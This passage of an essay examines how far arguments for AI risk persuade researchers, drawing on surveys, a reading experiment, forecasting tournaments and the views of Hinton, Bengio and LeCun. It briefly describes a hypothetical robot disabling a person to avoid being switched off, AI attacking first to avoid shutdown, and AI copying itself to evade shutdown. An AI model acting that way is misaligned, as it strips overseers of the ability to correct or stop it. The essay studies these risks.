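| Characteristic | Argument accepted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Works at a higher-ranked university | Both | 0.37 |
| Believes that AGI will happen | Alignment problem | 0.28 |
| Believes that AGI will happen | Instrumental incentives | 0.27 |
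| Had heard of AI safety | Alignment problem | 0.19 |

The correlation with university rank is the largest, but it came from a search through more than 300 pairs of variables with no correction for multiple comparisons, so chance alone could easily have produced it. If the correlation is real, it might be another sign of exposure, since several leading universities have AI safety groups.

The belief that AGI will happen is more obviously connected to the arguments. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to care what goals it would have, and Gates concluded that believing it will happen is close to a prerequisite for concern. People usually judge whether AGI is possible from their own knowledge of the technology, so this belief could also plausibly lead them both to encounter the arguments and to worry.

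Previous exposure made only a modest difference to whether researchers accepted the argument for AI alignment. About three quarters of them had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the roughly 57 who had never heard of alignment, 30 (a little over half) accepted the argument, compared with a little over 60% of those who had.

Unlike in the survey comparisons, everyone in this comparison had heard the argument by then, at least from Gates. If researchers who know the arguments are more sympathetic only because they have heard them, explaining them to everyone should remove most of the gap. A gap of about ten points remained, perhaps because of selection or because hearing an argument repeatedly has a greater effect. But that gap is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

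### Marius Hobbhahn's conversations

Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety with academics while he was a student in Tübingen, Germany. Most were with PhD students, and they ranged from brief chats beside a conference poster to invited talks. Unlike Gates, he didn't record answers systematically, so his account is his own impression of how people reacted.

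Hobbhahn found most people more open than he had expected. He had most success when he started from a technical problem, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a neural network. He then asked what could go wrong if a much more capable successor to the language model GPT-3 became uncontrollable. Academics took papers more seriously than blog posts and liked suggestions connected to their own research.

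Starting conversations with human extinction worked badly. People who couldn't see how AI might cause it tended to assume that the person raising it wanted attention or wasn't a serious researcher. Most of the researchers also found deliberate misuse, such as government surveillance, far more plausible than a machine pursuing the wrong goal, though they usually held this view less firmly after some discussion.

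He also had more success when he explained why some researchers were worried instead of trying to convince people. He thought being pressed to agree can feel like a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, similarly likens academics' suspicion of the AI safety field to the wariness people feel towards someone who wants to convert them to a religion.

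Hobbhahn advises leaving out extinction unless someone asks, so his successes are difficult to count as persuasion about catastrophe. Many of the people who agreed with him probably agreed only that uncontrollable or poorly understood AI is a problem. The GovAI survey showed that researchers can support safety work while giving catastrophe a very low probability.

Hobbhahn writes that academics rarely acted even when they accepted that AI safety was a big problem and knew how they could contribute. Some preferred to describe their existing work as safety research, and many knew they could miss out on publications and jobs if they switched topics. He later estimated that probably fewer than one in ten people meaningfully changed their actions. By then he was talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so his estimate can't be compared directly with the 15% of Gates's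 researchers who reported a new action.

The two accounts also differ on seniority. Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, and suggested this was because they had more invested in their current research and had seen earlier waves of AI hype come to nothing. In Gates's interviews, researchers who accepted the arguments had more highly cited work, on average, than those who didn't. Hobbhahn spoke to only a handful of professors, so his impression is the weaker evidence.

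His conversations became easier over the years, and he offers several explanations. He had become more senior and better at explaining the problem, other people had produced more rigorous versions of the arguments, and AI had improved enough for academics to picture the danger. These changes all happened at about the same time, so we can't tell from an account like his how much each one mattered.

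### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most famous researchers to change their minds in public, did so in 2023. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio had both known about the arguments for AI risk for years.

Hinton accepted a central part of the AI risk arguments as early as 2015, when he said in a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he did not expect machines to become more intelligent than people before 2070. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he had thought such AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

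The performance of recent language models had changed Hinton's estimate. He said in interviews that GPT-4 had far more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, which suggested to him that its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. He also stressed that many copies of a digital model can learn different things and share them almost instantly. That argument was new to him, but it was about how capable machines could become. He had always been pessimistic about whether people could control a more intelligent machine.

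Bengio's case is similar. In 2019 he joined a public Facebook discussion in which Stuart Russell and LeCun argued about instrumental convergence. Russell described a robot that gets a reward r for fetching coffee and faces a probability p that someone will switch it off first. The robot's expected reward is (1 − p)r if it leaves that person alone and r if it can disable them without penalty, so it will disable them however small p is. Bengio asked LeCun how he would respond.

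Bengio had seen a precise version of the argument more than three years before he began warning the public. In July 2023, he told the US Senate that the leap in capability in systems such as ChatGPT had surprised him. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades.

His account also includes personal reasons. In an August 2023 essay, he described how hard it is for AI researchers to accept that their life's work could be harmful. This could explain why an argument he already knew had little effect on him for so long. He has since spoken about fearing for the future of his children and grandson. His change of mind also led him to found LawZero, an organisation to develop safer AI, and he was its scientific director when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in April 2026.

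Neither man's concern seems to have risen because he had just encountered the arguments. New capabilities shortened their timelines, and short timelines frightened them because of arguments they already knew. The effect of knowing the arguments (C₁ − C₀ in the earlier notation) may be close to zero for a researcher who expects human-level AI in 2100, but large once the same researcher expects it in 2035. Two studies of exposure that use the same essay a few years apart could therefore find almost no effect the first time and a substantial one the second.

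These explanations are still self-reports. Hinton and Bengio can say what they remember thinking, but they can't observe how they would have reacted to GPT-4 if they had never heard of the alignment problem. Someone who has changed their mind may also settle on the explanation that sounds most reasonable, which for a scientist is likely to be that they saw new evidence.

### Yann LeCun and the problem with studying converts

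LeCun knew the same arguments and saw the same AI systems but was not persuaded. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, humans evolved this drive, and machines would have it only if someone built it in.

LeCun responded to Russell's coffee robot example by arguing that designers would have to be extraordinarily foolish to leave out safeguards. If the robot's objective includes a penalty for harming someone, the robot benefits from disabling a person only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, so a large enough penalty prevents it. Russell argues that designers can't list every harm in advance, and that a capable machine will find the ones they missed. Many of Gates's interviewees raised the same objection as LeCun.

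LeCun also drew a different conclusion from recent progress. He has argued since 2023 that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, and that human-level AI will require a different kind of system. His disagreement with Hinton and Bengio is partly about timelines and partly about whether engineers will build in adequate safeguards. Exposure to the arguments can't explain the disagreement, since all three had encountered them, and neither can different access to evidence about AI capabilities. However, LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta and, like Bengio, had reasons to want his life's work to be harmless.

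Hinton and Bengio both knew the arguments for AI risk and became worried. LeCun also knew them but did not. Someone who interviewed only Hinton and Bengio might conclude that the arguments persuade researchers once AI is impressive enough, and would miss that they don't persuade everyone. We can't estimate how often they do from three famous people, or from a much larger group of researchers who all became worried.

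Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers knew the arguments before ChatGPT, and that 20 of them became worried in the following year. All 20 could sincerely say the arguments had helped convince them. But if 80 of the other 800 also became worried, the rate was 10% in both groups and knowing the arguments made no difference. Interviews with only the 20 would not reveal this.

Many accounts of how researchers come to worry about AI cover only those who became worried. Transformer reports that many prominent AI safety researchers credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the field, with drawing them in, including his long Harry Potter fan fiction. Nobody has counted the readers who enjoyed the story but went into other work. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Such interviews can show what convinced people believe and why they say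 they believe it, but to estimate how often the arguments persuade, a study would also have to include people who heard them and remained unconvinced.

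## Testing the arguments by experiment and organised debate

An experimenter can rule out selection into exposure by deciding at random who reads the arguments. If a coin toss determines whether each participant gets an essay on AI risk or something unrelated, people who are already inclined to worry or who have short timelines are equally likely to end up in either group. In the notation introduced earlier, the average of C₀ is then the same in both groups apart from chance differences, and the remaining gap in concern is the average of C₁ − C₀, which is persuasion.

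Random assignment doesn't affect who agrees to take part, so non-response bias remains. An experiment also measures the average effect on all its participants, including those who would never have opened the essay on their own. Those participants may be harder to persuade than people who seek it out.

### Severin Field's reading experiment

Field ran an experiment of this kind within the 2025 survey that compared researchers' vocabulary with their concern. Respondents rated the survey's nine statements on a five-point scale, spent up to five minutes reading a passage, and then rated the statements again. The survey software gave each person one of four passages at random:

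- Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", the text that AI Impacts also used
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a warning that is mostly about other technologies
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which describes a dramatic near future
- a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline

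Of the 111 respondents, 87 continued past the reading. Afterwards, they were slightly less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more likely to say that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Neither change was statistically significant, and the four passages had similar effects. Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing.

The 24 people who left are a bigger problem than they would be in an ordinary survey. If sceptics got irritated with Aschenbrenner's scenario and quit, but finished the WIRED article, the remaining Aschenbrenner readers would be more worried on average than the WIRED readers, even if he had persuaded nobody. Comparing each person's ratings before and after the reading reduces this bias.

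Field takes the small shifts as evidence that researchers' worldviews resist change. But the experiment was too small to distinguish resistance from a moderate effect.

### How large an effect the experiment could detect

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of n people each, whose ratings have a standard deviation of s, the smallest difference that gives this much power is roughly

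d = 2.8 × s × √(2/n)

The 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for a study to pass the threshold four times out of five.

Dividing 87 readers among four passages leaves about 22 for each. Ratings of the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19, so a passage would have had to shift the average rating by about one point on the five-point scale for the experiment to detect the effect reliably. Before the reading, academics rated the statement 3.27 on average and AI safety researchers rated it 1.57. A five-minute passage would therefore have had to move the average academic more than halfway towards the AI safety researchers' view.

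Measuring the change in each person's rating is more precise because it removes lasting differences between people. If the two ratings have a correlation of r, the change has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − r)). With a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for answers given minutes apart, the standard deviation is 0.75.

| Comparison | Smallest difference with 80% power |
|---|---|
| Two passages, final ratings | 1.0 points |
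| Two passages, change in ratings | 0.6 points |
| The three warnings together against WIRED, change in ratings | 0.5 points |

Suppose that Russell's passage moves one reader in five by a full point and the WIRED article moves nobody. The average difference would be 0.2 points, which would be impressive for a few minutes of reading, but an experiment of this size would miss it about 86% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 220 readers per passage, ten times as many as Field had.

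Many participants had also seen the argument before. Only a third had never heard of the alignment problem or had heard of it but knew nothing more, which would be about seven of the 22 people who read Russell. For most of the others the passage was a reminder, and a first exposure may well have a larger effect than a later one. The baseline wasn't entirely neutral either, since an article about malicious uses of AI can also make people worry.

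### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested several months of argument rather than five minutes, as reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October, asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources. Only 32 of the 169 participants were AI specialists, so the results are mostly about people who are not machine learning researchers.

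Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode *#200* (2024). Participants first made their forecasts in private. They then discussed and revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts over the four stages. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

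| Median chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |

The gap between the AI experts' and the superforecasters' estimates shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high at the end, compared with 12 times at the start. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

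Both medians fell. The superforecasters did not become more concerned after months of contact with more worried experts, and the AI experts halved their estimate. The sceptics' arguments may have persuaded some of the AI experts. Karger also suggests that they may have been reassured by the growing attention to AI safety in the news. The study had no control group that made forecasts for four months without debating, so we can't tell how much the estimates would have changed anyway.

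A debate also exposes people to both sides. If one argument raises someone's estimate of the risk and the reply lowers it by the same amount, the net change is zero even though both were persuasive. A researcher who reads only Russell's essay sees no opposing reply that could offset its effect.

Much of the debate was about matters Russell's essay doesn't address. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar says the core disputes were whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way of killing everyone. Sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that it might use engineered diseases or invent new weapons, and might need to succeed only once. Participants also discussed instrumental convergence,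 such as the possibility that a system would attack first to avoid being switched off. But a forecaster could accept both of Russell's points and still think extinction very unlikely.

Different AGI timelines explain part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, this time assuming AGI would arrive by 2070. Among respondents, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high as the superforecasters'.

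### Why so few people changed their minds

One explanation is fatigue. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A participant who commented on the institute's announcement recalled spending around 90 minutes on a single forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime. Their team had about a dozen members, most of them anonymous.

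Dropout could also have hidden some persuasion. The final figures for AI extinction include 29 of the 32 AI experts, so they probably count the last forecasts of people who had already left. Anyone who quit before the teams merged would appear unpersuaded by arguments they never heard. Karger accepts that the uneven dropout could make the results understate how much people changed their minds, but thinks most of those who left would not have changed theirs much.

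Participants also distrusted each other's sources. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion. Such exchanges made no progress. In others, one participant pointed out a fact the other had overlooked, and the other changed their forecast. The quality of discussion varied so much that the tournament is a poor guide to how much the best version of the arguments could change people's views.

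A third explanation is that people's estimates of AI risk depend on their broader view of the world. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile, or that governments usually respond badly to danger, will find many catastrophes plausible, and an argument about utility functions is unlikely to change that view.

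Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the lack of movement. They argue that it makes more sense if participants were looking for support for what they already believed than if they were weighing the evidence impartially. People can do this more freely when a forecast is about 2100, because nobody will be able to confront them with the outcome. In support, the paper reports that those most convinced of AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried other people were.

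The same pattern could have an innocent cause. As Karger pointed out in the interview, a flat line and the start of an exponential curve look similar, so two people who expect similar progress over the next two years can reasonably disagree about the next eighty. The overestimates of other people's concern are harder to explain this way, though they might come from spending time mainly with people who are also worried.

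By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four benchmarks, and the experts gave 24.6%. One was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

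Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so neither side can cite its record so far as a reason for the other to defer. But the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk are out of date by their own reasoning. They made those estimates before ChatGPT came out, and AI has since progressed much faster than they expected. They also said that the arrival of AGI by 2070 would more than quadruple the risk.

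### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Some critics of the tournament thought its participants had to cover too many subjects and engaged too little with each. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore had 22 people spend eight weeks on AI alone. The 11 sceptics had all given very low estimates in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls.

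| | Median time spent | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 hours | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 31 hours | 25% | 20% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the lack of agreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

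The two groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI, including huge falls in population or wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. Such people might therefore look much further apart on a survey question that ends in 2100 than on one with no end date, like the one in ESPAI.

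The sceptics and the concerned participants also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disputes came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for predicting the future.

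The sceptics were more open to demonstrations. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, but they thought the chance of that finding was only about 1%. On average, the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points.

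Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers became more or less worried. If machine learning researchers also take cues from colleagues, an argument that persuades a few respected people could eventually influence many others who never examined it closely. An experiment that questions individuals minutes after they read an essay would miss this effect.

### Undecided researchers

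The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so they poorly represent researchers with no settled view. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament about existential risk without coming to share the experts' concern, so the follow-up tested whether more debate would persuade people whom earlier debate had not. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, ten are firm sceptics, ten are firmly worried and 80 are undecided. If the arguments persuade a quarter of the undecided researchers and nobody else, 20 of the 100 change their minds, but a study of only the ten sceptics and ten worried researchers would find no effect.

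Measuring change in percentage points also makes the sceptics look more stubborn than they may be. An argument that triples the odds of catastrophe would raise a 25% estimate to 50% and a 5% estimate to 14%, but a 0.1% estimate only to 0.3%. In the follow-up, the sceptics' odds rose by about a fifth and the concerned participants' odds fell by about a quarter, so the two groups moved by broadly similar amounts.

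Even this movement towards each other may not be the result of persuasion. People selected for extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones when asked again, because some of them happened to answer unusually high or low the first time. This effect, called regression to the mean, would bring the two groups slightly closer together even if nobody found the other side's arguments convincing. A machine learning researcher who has barely thought about AI risk and writes down 5% has no such firm position to defend, and the follow-up included nobody like that.
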